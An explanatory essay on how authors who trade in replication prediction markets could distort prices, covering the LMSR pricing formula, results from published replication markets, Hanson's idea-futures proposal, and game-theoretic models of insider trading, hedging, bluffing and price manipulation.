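# Manipulation of research prediction markets when traders are also authors

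## How a research prediction market works

In a research prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated scientific claim later holds up. Another team usually tests the claim with a replication, repeating the original study on new participants and looking for the same result. Traders buy if they expect the replication to succeed and sell if they expect it to fail, and the final price serves as a forecast. Psychologists and economists have run such markets since 2012, mostly as experiments, with the organisers' money and a few dozen traders per claim.

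The people who know most about a claim are usually the ones who produced it, and the basic design lets them trade on it. An author-trader is a person or AI agent who both produces a claim and trades on it. Author-traders can add information to the price that nobody else has, but they may also want a high price whether or not the claim is true. Following a single contract from start to finish helps show where that could do damage.

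### One claim, from listing to payout

In an invented example, a journal has published the claim that people solve more anagrams after a ten-minute walk, and a second laboratory plans to repeat the experiment. Market organisers turn the claim into a yes-or-no question: will the replication find an effect in the same direction, with a p-value below 0.05? (A p-value below 0.05 means that a result at least this strong would occur less than one time in twenty if walking made no difference.) Putting the question on the market is called listing. Traders can then buy a YES contract, which pays $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails, or a NO contract, which pays $1 if it fails.

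The price of YES opens at 50 cents. The price can be read as a probability because a contract that has a 70% chance of paying $1 is worth 70 cents on average, so a trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain by buying at any lower price. One trader finds the walking study convincing and spends $10 on YES. She gets about 19 contracts and raises the price to roughly 55 cents. Another trader notices that the original experiment had only thirty participants. He spends $31 on NO, gets about 60 contracts, and pushes the price of YES down to 40 cents. Trading closes after two weeks with the forecast at 40%.

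Months later, the replication shows no significant effect. The market then goes to settlement, the step that decides whether the claim held and pays the contracts. The first trader loses her $10, and the second collects $60 on an outlay of $31. Together they paid in only $41, so the market's sponsor covers the remaining amount, about $19.

### The price formula

The two traders never dealt with each other. Both dealt with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. Without one, a market with twenty or thirty participants would spend most of its time waiting for a buyer and a seller to turn up together. Most replication markets use a formula that the economist Robin Hanson devised, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give it for any number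 of outcomes. With two outcomes and a $1 contract, the price of YES is

p = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

Here s is the number of YES contracts the market maker has sold minus the number of NO contracts it has sold, and b is the liquidity parameter, which the organisers fix in advance. Before the market maker sells any contracts, s is zero and the price is one half.

Every contract sold raises the price of the next one, so the bill for a large purchase is the sum of all the prices along the way. That sum equals the change in b ln(e^(s/b) + 1). Since 1 − p is the same thing as 1/(e^(s/b) + 1), the bill depends only on where the price starts and where it ends:

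cost of buying the price up from p0 to p = b ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p))

Buying NO to push the price down from p0 to p costs b ln(p0/p), by the same reasoning.

The settings in the anagram example are those of a real set of markets. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, set b at 100 and gave each trader $100 to play with. They report that a $10 investment moves a price from 50% to about 55%, and that a trader who puts the whole $100 into one claim moves it to 82%. The formula agrees. Ten dollars is a tenth of b, so 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^(−0.1), which is 0.452, and the price lands at 54.8%. A hundred dollars makes it 0.5 × e^(−1), or 0.184, and the price lands at 81.6%. (The paper gives the unit of b as "points", at a hundred points to the dollar. That must be a slip: with b at one dollar, the same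 $10 would drive the price above 99.99%. The reported moves only fit b = $100.)

Each additional percentage point costs more as the price approaches 100%. Moving the price from 50% to 90% costs $161, which is more than a single one of these accounts held.

As Chen and colleagues note, a risk-neutral trader who considers only the present trade does best by moving the price to her true opinion, whatever that is. This is the main attraction of the LMSR. If she moves the price from p0 to p, she makes a profit of b ln(p/p0) if the claim holds and loses what she paid if it fails. Suppose she believes the chance is 70% and the price is 50%. Buying until the price reaches 70% costs her $51 and makes a profit of $34 if the claim holds, so her average gain is about $8. Stopping earlier or later gives a lower average. The guarantee is weaker for traders who think several moves ahead. Honesty is still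 an equilibrium for them, provided that their private information is independent given the true outcome.

That calculation also assumes that the trader gains only what the contract pays. The assumption fails for an author whose next grant depends on the price.

The formula also determines how much the sponsor can lose. If the market opens at 50%, closes at p, and the claim holds, the market maker pays out b ln(2p) more than it took in. The loss approaches its maximum, b ln 2, as the closing price nears certainty on the correct side. At b = $100, that maximum is $69 per claim, or about $3,050 for a set of 44 claims. Sponsors can raise b to make prices harder to move, but the maximum loss rises in proportion. At b = $1,000, a $10 trade moves the price only from 50% to 50.5%, but the sponsor can lose up to $693 per claim.

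### How well the prices have predicted

The claims in the 2015 paper came from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a collaboration that repeated experiments from the 2008 volumes of three leading psychology journals. Dreber and colleagues opened markets on 23 of the replications in November 2012 and on 21 more in October 2014. Each round lasted two weeks. They recruited traders through the mailing list of the Open Science Framework, a platform where researchers share plans and data, and in the second round also through the project's own list. Forty-seven people traded in the first round and 45 in the second. The rules barred anyone running a replication from trading on it. Before trading began, participants gave their own probability for each study in a survey, so the organisers could compare the average answer with the market prices.

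These markets were very small, each with 18 to 40 active traders and 28 to 108 trades in total. A trader who spread her $100 evenly over the 23 claims of the first round could have moved each price by about two percentage points.

Forty-one of the 44 replications finished in time for the paper. Counting a final price above 50% as a forecast of success, the prices were correct for 29 of them (71%). The survey average was correct for 23 of 40 (58%), and weighting the answers by self-rated expertise lowered that to 20.

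Only 16 of the 41 studies replicated, so predicting failure for every study would have been right for 25 of them, or 61%. The markets' 71% is respectable compared with a coin toss, and it beats that strategy by four studies. Nobody knew beforehand that failure would be so common, and the traders didn't expect it. The average final price was 55%, while 39% of the studies replicated.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the 2015 markets with three later projects, covering experimental economics, classic and recent psychology findings, and social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. About half of the 103 findings replicated, so making the same guess every time would have been right about half the time. Final market prices predicted 75 outcomes correctly (73%) and surveys predicted 68 (66%), a difference that could be due to chance. The markets'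 forecasts were also closer to the outcomes on average (0.38 away, against 0.42 for the surveys), and this difference is probably not due to chance.

In the pooled data, traders overestimated how often findings would replicate. The average price was 63%, but 49% of findings replicated. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, only three replicated. Of those priced at 50% or above, 25 failed to replicate, which is about a third. A low price was therefore a much better guide than a high one. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of the findings that failed may still be real, since the replications in two of the projects were too small to catch a weak effect. Even so, an author would want a high price, and high prices are less reliable than low ones even before anyone tries to manipulate them.

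*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on markets that ran in December 2019 and September 2020 on well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69, compared with 0.58 in the pooled data. Prices and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly. Sixteen studies replicated, so predicting that every study would replicate would have been right 16 times. The average price, at 70%, was again well above the success rate of 57%. The study can't overturn the pooled result, because it covers only 28 replications and had no preregistered analysis plan, but it doesn't strengthen that result either.

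Some of the information in these prices comes from the original p-values, which anyone can look up. In the pooled data, findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for findings with weaker p-values. The organisers of a later market, on claims from early papers about COVID-19, used p-values to set the opening prices. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024) reports that those opening prices classified 76% of the outcomes correctly, and the final prices 69%. The sample was small and the error ranges overlap, so this is not good evidence that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is also no sign that it improved them.

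Without the p-value, traders may have little to base their forecasts on. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (2021) describes markets on 22 hypotheses that no earlier study had tested, and finds little evidence that the 39 participants could predict the results. This sample is also tiny. But an author's private knowledge would matter most in a market on untested claims, because outsiders have so little information.

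In all these cases the organisers had fixed the list of replications before trading began. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) instead used market prices to choose most of the replications. They listed 41 online experiments, told the 162 traders that the twelve with the highest and the twelve with the lowest final prices would be replicated, and chose two more at random. Without the random draw, traders would have had reason to ignore every claim likely to end up in the middle. Under this design, a trader who moves a price can also change whether a claim is tested. The final prices sorted the claims fairly well, as ten of the top twelve replicated and four of the bottom twelve did.

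Some selection of claims for replication is hard to avoid, because replications cost far more than contracts. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes how SCORE, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA set up to measure the credibility of social science, collected forecasts on 3,000 claims from markets and surveys. The programme's replication results, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), cover 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of those claims held up. Organisers therefore need a rule for settling contracts on untested claims. In the first round of the 2015 markets, Dreber and colleagues paid out contracts on unfinished replications at their market value. This was a sensible way to end a small experiment, but it meant that the payout on those contracts depended on the market price instead of a replication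 result.

### Hanson's proposal

Replication markets are a much more cautious version of the "idea futures" that Hanson proposed in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990; journal version 1995). Hanson complained that academics are rewarded for telling a good story rather than for being right, and that peer review is a popularity contest in which reviewers risk nothing. Under his plan, anybody could word a claim, find an organisation willing to judge it later, and open it for trading. Researchers who made a public claim would have to back it with at least a token bet, and public registries would record the results. Funding agencies could subsidise markets on the questions they cared about without having to choose people or methods.

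His historical example is Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed for decades. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance he would be proved right. His opponents would then have had to accept that estimate or bet against it, because ridicule alone would not have moved the price.

Hanson illustrates the role he intended for authors with an invented physics laboratory. A foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino. The laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and finds at most a 0.1% chance that the mass lies above a certain value, while the market price puts that chance at 4%. The laboratory keeps its result secret and quietly bets against a high mass until the price reaches 2.5%, then publishes and does its best to persuade everyone that the experiment was sound. When the price has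 dropped to 0.7%, it starts to sell, and it comes out with $400,000. Under this system, researchers are meant to fund their work by trading on their own unpublished findings and then arguing publicly for the side they bet on, so doing this is not an abuse.

Judges would have a harder job in Hanson's scheme than in a replication market, which settles within months under a rule that leaves little room for dispute. Hanson's claims might not be judged for decades, and he expected most traders to sell long before then. Traders would choose which judges to bet with, and judges might have to bet that a later, more expensive panel would uphold their ruling. Hanson also relied on traders to be wary, and warned them about strangers who offer odd bets. He suggested that whoever words a claim should bet that it won't be thrown out as too vague, which would give that person a stake in wording it clearly.

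### The roles

A research prediction market needs six things done, and the two designs hand them to different people. (Hanson uses "author" for the person who words the question. In the table that person is the lister, and the author is whoever produced the scientific claim.)

| Role | Task | 2015 replication markets | Hanson's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Produces the claim | Psychologists who published in 2008 | Any researcher |
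| Trader | Buys and sells contracts | Invited researchers with $100 each | Anyone, with authors expected to bet |
| Lister | Words the claim and opens the market | The organisers, with the replication team's approval | Anyone |
| Replicator | Produces the evidence that tests the claim | Teams in the Reproducibility Project | Any laboratory that sees a profit in it |
| Judge | Decides whether the claim held | A fixed rule: same direction, p below 0.05 | A judging organisation, for a fee |
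| Sponsor | Covers the market maker's losses | Research foundations | Funding agencies and philanthropists |

In the 2015 markets, the organisers chose claims that were already several years old, other teams ran the tests, and a rule fixed in advance determined the outcome. A trader could influence a price only with the $100 in their account. Hanson's plan lets one researcher be author, trader and lister at once, and the neutrino laboratory he describes also supplies the evidence that moves the price. Problems arise when one party holds several of these roles. An author who trades knows things that the other traders don't. If the same author also lists the claim, they choose what everyone else bets on, and if they take part in the replication or the judging, they can influence which side gets paid.

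## What an author gains by trading on their own claim

Suppose the psychologist who published the walking study trades in the market on her own claim. She might know something about the study that other traders don't. She might want insurance against the embarrassment of a failed replication. Or she might want to raise the price because a funder or hiring committee will look at it. Trading on knowledge improves the forecast, but the other two motives can distort it. Someone who sees only the trades often can't tell which motive is behind them.

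### Knowing more than the other traders

A published study has insiders in much the same way that a company does. Hanson spent only two short paragraphs on insider trading. He wrote, "Fortunately nature has no insiders or employees," and the one similar problem he allowed was a laboratory employee who trades on a secret result before the laboratory does. This is about right for the mass of the neutrino, since nobody has seen the answer in advance. But traders in a replication market bet on whether one particular study will come out the same way again, which depends partly on how the first result came about. The author knows how many participants she dropped, how many outcomes she measured, and whether an earlier version of the experiment failed.

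Knowing about a single unreported failure can greatly change an author's forecast. Suppose that one in ten hypotheses of this kind is true, and that an experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. Readers who see one significant result and assume it was the only attempt should put the chance that the effect is real at 64%, and the chance that a replication with the same error rates succeeds at 53%. An author who knows that she also ran the experiment once without success should put the chance of a successful replication at 25%, or at 10% if she knows of two failures.

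To work out what this knowledge is worth, let q be the trader's own belief that the claim will hold, and suppose she moves the price from p0 to p. She makes b ln(p/p0) if the claim holds, as before. If it fails, the payoff formula that Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, give for the LMSR yields b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)), which is a loss if she pushed the price up. Weighting the two results by q and 1 − q gives

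expected profit = b [KL(q||p0) − KL(q||p)]

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a stated probability fits a belief:

KL(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

KL(q||p) is the average penalty, on a logarithmic scale, for stating p when the right probability is q. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1 while q stays in between. A trader therefore expects to profit from moving the price closer to her belief and to lose from moving it further away. An honest trade sets p equal to q, which makes KL(q||p) zero and leaves an expected profit of b KL(q||p0). *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the same result.

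In the market with b = $100 that opens at 50%, the author who gives her study a 25% chance of replicating buys NO until the price of YES falls to 25%. She spends $69, makes a $41 profit if the replication fails, and expects to gain about $13. Her trade improves the forecast, and the sponsor has paid for information that the journal never printed. The incentive is small, though. Even an author who was certain that her study would fail could earn at most b ln 2, or $69, from a 50% opening, which is also the most the sponsor can lose. She has to weigh that gain against any harm a low price would do her.

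### Insurance against a failed replication

Hanson saw betting against one's own project as a useful service. One of his examples is cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion could take place in a jar at room temperature. The founders of a cold fusion company were gambling both that the effect was real and that their company was the best one to develop it. By also betting against cold fusion in a market, they could have insured against the first risk and kept only the second.

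An author could insure her reputation the same way. Suppose she thinks the replication has an even chance of success, and that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her after a failure (when she may be looking for a job) as after a success. Starting from 50%, she buys NO until the price of YES is 33%. She spends $41, makes a profit of $29 if the replication fails, and loses $5.89 on average, which acts as her insurance premium. Her trade lowers the price by 17 points, although she had no bad news. Traders who recognise her account may well take the purchase as an admission that she doubts her claim, and buy NO too.

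Hanson expected risk preferences to cause only minor distortions, unless people's beliefs are correlated with their stakes outside the market and those stakes approach their total wealth. Authors plausibly meet the first condition, because those who believe a claim most firmly are often those whose careers depend on it. But a $100 account can't make up for damage to a career, so hedging is probably a weak motive in markets as small as those of 2015. It would deserve more attention if authors could stake thousands of dollars.

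### A payoff from the price itself

In 2005 and 2006, General Electric's energy division piloted Imagination Markets, where employees traded contracts on ideas for new technology. The ideas with the highest average price over the last five days of trading won research funding, as Chen, Gao and colleagues recount in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. An employee whose own idea was being traded would have had a clear reason to buy contracts on it, whatever they thought of its prospects.

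An author who gains from the market price itself, apart from any trading profit, has an outside payoff. Wanting the claim to be true is a different incentive. A risk-neutral trader who cares only about the outcome trades as she would without that stake, because her trades don't change the outcome.

Hanson also considered this motive, using the example of a food company that wants to hide evidence that peanut butter is deadly. The company could bet to lower the odds, but it would knowingly lose money, with no obvious limit on future spending, and its own employees could bet against it anonymously. He assumed a liquid market with many experienced speculators. It is less clear how far other traders would correct a false price in a market with thirty participants.

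To see how far an author would go if nobody interfered, let her receive k times the final price from outside the market. With k = $100, each percentage point is worth a dollar to her. She wants to maximise

kp + b [KL(q||p0) − KL(q||p)]

Raising the price slightly earns her k per unit of price. It costs her b(p − q)/(p(1 − p)) per unit, which is b times the slope of the divergence. She stops where gain and cost are equal:

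p − q = (k/b) p(1 − p)

The opening price p0 has dropped out. It affects how much she pays, but not where she stops.

If an author has no special knowledge, so that q and p0 are both 0.5, and k = b = $100, the condition reduces to p² = 0.5 and she pushes the price to 70.7%. She spends $53.48 on YES contracts and makes a profit of $34.66 if the replication succeeds, so with even odds she expects to lose $9.41 on the trade. The higher price brings her $20.71 from outside the market, which leaves her $11.30 better off on average. Other values of k give the following results, with b = $100 and a belief and opening price of 50%.

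| Outside payoff k | Price she chooses | Spent on YES | Expected trading loss | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 52.5% | $5.12 | $0.12 | $0.25 |
| $50 | 61.8% | $26.93 | $2.87 | $5.90 |
| $100 | 70.7% | $53.48 | $9.41 | $20.71 |
| $1,000 | 95.2% | $235.37 | $85.46 | $452.49 |

Any outside payoff, however small, gives the author a reason to push the price away from her belief. For small pushes, her trading loss grows with the square of the distance, while her outside gain grows in proportion to it, so a small enough push always gains her more than it loses. The price stays near her belief when b is large relative to k.

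When k equals b, the most profitable price for the author is the square root of her belief. For the author who knows about one failed attempt and believes 25%, that is 50%, which is already the market price, so she doesn't trade. Selling until the price matched her belief would earn her $13 in the market but cost her $25 outside it. As a result, the price never reflects the failed attempt. This may be a worse problem than false buying, because it leaves no suspicious trade to find.

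The calculation assumes that the author is risk-neutral. A cautious author would push the price less, because after buying YES she would lose money as well as reputation if the replication failed. The calculation also sets no budget limit, although an author with a $100 account can't get the price above 82% however large k is. It assumes that she trades last, so nobody sells after her. Finally, it treats the outcome as fixed. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) drops that assumption by letting traders vote on the result.

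The payoff may also jump at a particular price instead of rising smoothly. For example, a funder might support every claim that closes at 80% or above. An author who thinks 50% is the right price for her claim would lose an average of $22.31 by pushing it from 50% to 80%. She would need $91.63 to do so, which one of the 2015 accounts would cover. The purchase would be worthwhile if the grant were worth more than $22.31 to her.

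### When the other traders know about the payoff

If everyone knew that the author's k equalled b, they could square a price of 70.7% to recover her true belief of 50%. Her push would then no longer raise the final price, and she would gain nothing from it. An author with good news who expects others to discount her trades also has a reason to push further than before. Chen, Gao and colleagues use game theory to work out what happens in a simple market when each side anticipates the other.

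The model market has two traders, Alice and Bob, and Alice can stand for the author. Each has one piece of private news, good or bad. Alice trades once, then Bob sees the new price and trades once. Alice also receives an outside payoff that depends on the price after Bob's trade, and both traders know this. In one worked example, rescaled here to b = $100, the outside payoff is $100 times the final price. Alice believes the event has a 64% chance of happening if her news is good and a 54% chance if it is bad.

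In this example, if Bob believed whatever Alice's price implied, she would gain by trading dishonestly when she had bad news. She could move the price to 64%, as if the news were good. That would cost her $2.10 on average compared with an honest trade, but it would raise the price she expects Bob to leave by ten points, which is worth $10 to her. Bob therefore can't assume that a price of 64% means Alice has good news.

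If Alice has good news, she can still get Bob to believe her, but she has to push the price higher than her information justifies. If her news is bad, pushing the price to 74.7% loses her the $10 she could gain by fooling Bob, so she won't go any higher. If her news is good, she expects to win the bet more often and would go as high as 82.7%. So with good news she trades to 74.7%, and Bob can conclude that the news is good. With bad news she trades honestly to 54%. Bob learns what she knows in both cases, and the final price combines his information with hers. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare it to Michael Spence's model of the job market, where productive workers pay for an education that teaches them nothing useful because less productive workers would find it too costly to imitate them.

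An author with good news loses about $2.80 on average by trading to 74.7% instead of 64%. Bob collects that money because he trades against a price she deliberately set too high. With bad news, she loses nothing by trading honestly. The sponsor's expected total payout is the same as if both traders were honest. An outside payoff that everyone knows about therefore moves money from authors with good claims to whoever trades after them.

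This solution depends on an author with good news being willing to push the price at least as far as an author with bad news would. This is always true if Alice's news and Bob's are independent. Chen, Gao and colleagues construct a case where it isn't, in which one trader's good news almost always comes with the other's bad news. When Alice's news is bad, Bob's is almost certainly good, and fooling him would lift the final price from near zero to near 100%. When her news is good, Bob's is almost certainly bad, and the price ends near zero whether he believes her or not. The author with bad news has far more to gain, so no price is high enough to prove that the news is good, and some information is inevitably lost.

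Even when a separating equilibrium exists, the traders may not reach it. For some payoffs there is also an equilibrium in which Bob treats every price except one as a sign of bad news. Alice then sets that price whatever she knows, and Bob learns nothing. Chen, Gao and colleagues think separation is more plausible, partly because an author with bad news could never profit from setting certain prices, so Bob has no good reason to treat those prices as signs of bad news. They acknowledge that this argument rules out only some of the uninformative equilibria.

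The most discouraging result concerns traders whose motives are uncertain. Suppose Bob knows only that Alice may have an outside payoff. If she has none and her news is good, she moves the price to 64%. If she has the payoff and her news is bad, she can make the same trade for $2.10. No equilibrium separates these two cases if an author with bad news would be willing to push the price beyond 64%. Bob therefore has to discount the price even when Alice has no outside payoff, and people who rely on the forecast get a worse one. Research markets would often have this problem, since few traders know how much a colleague's next grant depends on a price, and with anonymous accounts they wouldn't know which colleague was trading.

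Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model a market where uncertainty about the price a manipulator wants can improve accuracy, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so encourages people to become informed. In practice, this correction also depends on how much money traders have. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites work in which well-funded or strongly motivated traders keep prices distorted for meaningful periods. When an author trades on her own claim, other traders can study the published paper but can't look up a failed attempt she never reported. If only she has the relevant information, higher profits from informed trading won't help them get it.

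### Bluffing and waiting for trading profit

An author with nothing to gain outside the market may still mislead it if she can trade more than once. She can bluff by betting against her own information so that others trade on a false price, then profit by correcting their mistakes. She can also wait to trade. Either way, she gives up some profit at first, and whether she gains overall depends on how her information relates to other traders' information.

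Suppose the author has an unreported pilot study and another trader has run a separate pilot. If the effect is real, both pilots were likely to find it, but someone who already knew whether it was real could learn nothing more about one pilot's result from the other's. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the only equilibrium in this case is for both to trade honestly and immediately. The pilots are partial substitutes, so the price already reflects some of what the second trader knows, and both want to trade first.

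An author can profit more by waiting to trade when her information and another trader's are worth more together than separately. Suppose the author knows whether her effect appears only in a laboratory, and another trader knows whether the replicating team will test people online. Each has a 50% chance of being true, and the replication fails only if both are. The market price is already 75%. With b = $100, whoever trades first expects to make about $22, and whoever trades second expects about $35, because the second trader can see from the price what the first one knew. An author who can trade both before and after the other trader should therefore not trade the first time. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that this extra profit from combining information makes bluffing attractive.

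The two facts in this example are independent and jointly determine the outcome. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues show that honest trading is not an equilibrium under such conditions, and that if trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen show that when the number of rounds is limited, a trader whose last turn comes after another trader's last turn holds back until that trader has finished. Traders therefore compete to trade late, which the researchers call probably the least desirable outcome for a market meant to collect information. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives the same pattern for two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice reveals her information on her first turn if their information is substitutes, and waits for Bob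 if it is complements.

Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, gives an example in which an expert gains by staying silent for two days. Every measurement of a quantity is off by the same unknown amount, too high or too low with equal probability, so anyone who sees one high and one low measurement can average them to get the exact answer. The expert receives a measurement on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives another on Tuesday. If she reveals Sunday's measurement, there is a 50% chance that Monday's will be off in the opposite direction and everyone will learn the answer. If she says nothing, there is a 75% chance that she can announce it herself by Tuesday.

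Research markets probably contain both kinds of information. Separate pilots and reanalyses look like substitutes, which helps protect a market that uses the LMSR. But *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that this protection can fail under the quadratic scoring rule, another common formula for rewarding forecasts, even when the signals are independent given the outcome. Ban finds that it also fails under the logarithmic rule when two traders' normally distributed errors are closely correlated. Co-authors who worked from the same dataset would be an obvious case. Ban suggests making later trades less profitable to discourage waiting, as do Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues.

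There is little evidence that people behave this way. Gao and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which Jian and Sami found the predicted behaviour when the order of trading was fixed and everyone knew it. Traders in a replication market choose when to trade and don't know who will trade next, so bluffs are harder to plan.

An author could also mislead traders in one market to profit in another. Dimitrov and Sami model a trader who makes a misleading trade in one market, waits for another trader to repeat the error in a second market on a related event, and then profits by correcting it there. A researcher with several claims that rest on the same method could try this, and the loss in the first market would look like an honest mistake.

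Waiting can also slow down research. Hanson's neutrino laboratory had good reason to publish because its result clearly favoured one side of a bet. But he reasoned that when a finding's implications are unclear, its owner may prefer to withhold it until something else turns up, at the risk that somebody else finds it first. He pointed out that researchers already do this when they can't turn an idea into a paper. With a market, they would also have a financial reason to withhold the result.

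## What it costs to hold a false price in a thin market

An author who pushes up the price of her own claim needs it to stay up until the funder or hiring committee looks at it. The sums in the previous section were for an author who trades last. If trading continues, others may think the price is too high and bet against it, and she then has to pay again or let it fall. A thin market has so few traders or so little money that one participant can move the price noticeably, so raising the price is cheap. Whether it stays up depends on whether other traders find it worthwhile to bet against it.

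### A push and its correction

An author who gives her claim an even chance of replicating will receive $100 times the final price from outside the market. She spends $53.48 on 88 YES contracts, which moves the price from 50% to 70.7%. A second trader, who also thinks 50% is right, spends $34.66 on 88 NO contracts, which moves the price back to 50%. The market maker has now taken in $88.14 and will pay out $88.14 whatever the replication finds, so the two traders have in effect bet against each other. The second trader makes $53.48 if the replication fails and loses $34.66 if it succeeds. On average he gains $9.41, which is the amount she expects to lose on her contracts.

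The author still holds her contracts but has lost her outside gain. Pushing the price to 70.7% again would cost another $53.48, and she has only $46.52 left in a $100 account, enough to reach 68.6%. If the same trader corrects that too, he spends another $31.63. She is then out of money and he still has about $34, so one determined opponent with an equal account can beat her.

She can avoid this fight by making her push in the last minutes before trading closes. She can also push less. If there is a 50% chance that somebody will restore the price in time, her expected outside payoff halves, and her best price drops from 70.7% to 61.8%. This smaller distortion costs her less to create, and fewer people will bother to correct it because doing so earns a trader only $2.87 on average.

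Even $9.41 is poor pay if the trader has to spend an hour reading the paper first. Before he reads it, he doesn't know whether the author inflated the price or somebody had a good reason to buy. Suppose he thinks the right price is equally likely to be 50% or 70.7%, and an hour's reading would tell him which. Reading then earns him $9.41 half the time, or $4.71 on average. Without reading, he could sell until the price fell to the midpoint, 60.4%, and expect to make $2.44. The hour of reading therefore adds a little over $2, or nothing if another trader corrects the price first.

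A trader who does act may not push the price all the way back. These sums assume he doesn't mind risk. Suppose instead that he has $100 and logarithmic utility, which means losing half his money would hurt him as much as doubling it would please him. He would then stop at 60.6%. A second trader like him would take the price to 55.3%, and a third to just under 53%, each removing about half of the remaining gap. Using a model with risk-averse traders and a different pricing formula, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) also predict in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that a price reverts more slowly as it gets closer to its original level. Some traders may also raise their own estimates because the price has risen, which can make part of the push permanent. In an experiment across 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi could still detect the effects of five-point pushes after 60 days.

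### The case for welcoming manipulators

The author loses the $9.41 that the corrector gains. Hanson argues in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, that such losses make manipulators good for a market. He was answering a writer who feared that coal and oil companies would gladly lose money in a climate market if the false price helped them block legislation. Hanson accepts that an individual purchase raises the price if everyone else behaves as before. But he argues that when traders know rich manipulators may be present, they expect to win money from them, so they trade more and do more research. He expects prices, averaged over all the trades a manipulator might make, to be more accurate than if no manipulator could take part.

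The formal version, by Hanson and Oprea, adapts a model of stock trading by the economist Albert Kyle. In its simplest form, one informed trader places an order at the same time as people who trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total and sets the price accordingly. The informed trader's expected profit is

σ_v σ_u / 2

where σ_v measures the uncertainty about the asset's value and σ_u the typical size of the uninformed orders. If the uninformed orders double in size, the informed trader can hide an order twice as large and make twice the profit. The price is as accurate as before, because the larger informed order offsets the extra noise. If the trader can also pay for better information, the higher profit makes more of it worth buying, and the price becomes more accurate.

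In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has a target price that the other traders don't know. The other traders correct for the average target they expect, so a predictable bias has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the target works like the uninformed orders in Kyle's model. An LMSR market maker doesn't correct for the expected bias, because it moves the price by the same formula whoever is buying. In a replication market, other traders would have to make that correction with their own money.

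The model also assumes that traders are risk-neutral and face no budget limits or trading costs, and that everyone knows how badly the manipulator wants to move the price. For the argument to work in a research market, traders would have to expect manipulation and have enough capital to bet against it. They would also have to have an affordable way to learn the truth and be paid reasonably soon.

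Anyone can guess that authors prefer high prices, but traders in replication markets haven't been good at allowing for predictable optimism. Prices in the markets of 2019 and 2020 were again too high on average, although the 2015 paper had already reported this bias. Large markets have a related problem. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a US exchange, and found that traders bet too much on YES in markets that mostly settle NO. This money helps cover what market makers lose to better-informed traders, so losing bets do subsidise trading, roughly as Hanson describes, but they haven't eliminated the bias.

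Traders who watch for manipulation still have to distinguish it from inside knowledge. A reader of Hanson's post asked how a market could cancel a manipulator's trade without also cancelling the trade of an insider whose information nobody else can find. An author may be both manipulator and insider. If traders automatically bet against her purchases, they will also remove real good news from the price.

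Traders in the 2015 markets had little money. Correcting a single price from 70.7% to 50% would have taken more than a third of a trader's account, in a round with 23 claims. The economist Siemroth models which traders pay for information and finds that the incentive is strongest for those who have a lot of money or whose beliefs are close to the current price. The 2015 markets had no traders of the first kind. After an author pushes a price up, the traders whose beliefs are closest to it are those who already find the claim convincing, and they are the least likely to suspect that anything is wrong.

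Finding out the truth independently usually costs far more than a trader can earn from it in the market. Even a trader certain that the replication would fail could make at most $123 by betting against a price of 70.7%. That might pay for a day of work, but hardly for a pilot study. Hanson's neutrino laboratory could afford its experiment because the foundation had put millions into the market. To make $400,000 from the price changes he describes, the laboratory would need an LMSR market with b of about $33 million. The author learned about her failed pilots in her ordinary work, so she pays nothing extra for the information.

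Slow settlement reduces the reward further. The corrector puts up $34.66 and expects to gain $9.41, a return of 27%, which is attractive if the replication finishes within a few months. If he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a wait of about five years would erase the advantage. Selling early, as Hanson expected most traders to do, doesn't solve this, because selling his NO contracts back to the market maker pushes the price up again. His correction will last after he sells only if new evidence or other traders keep the price down.

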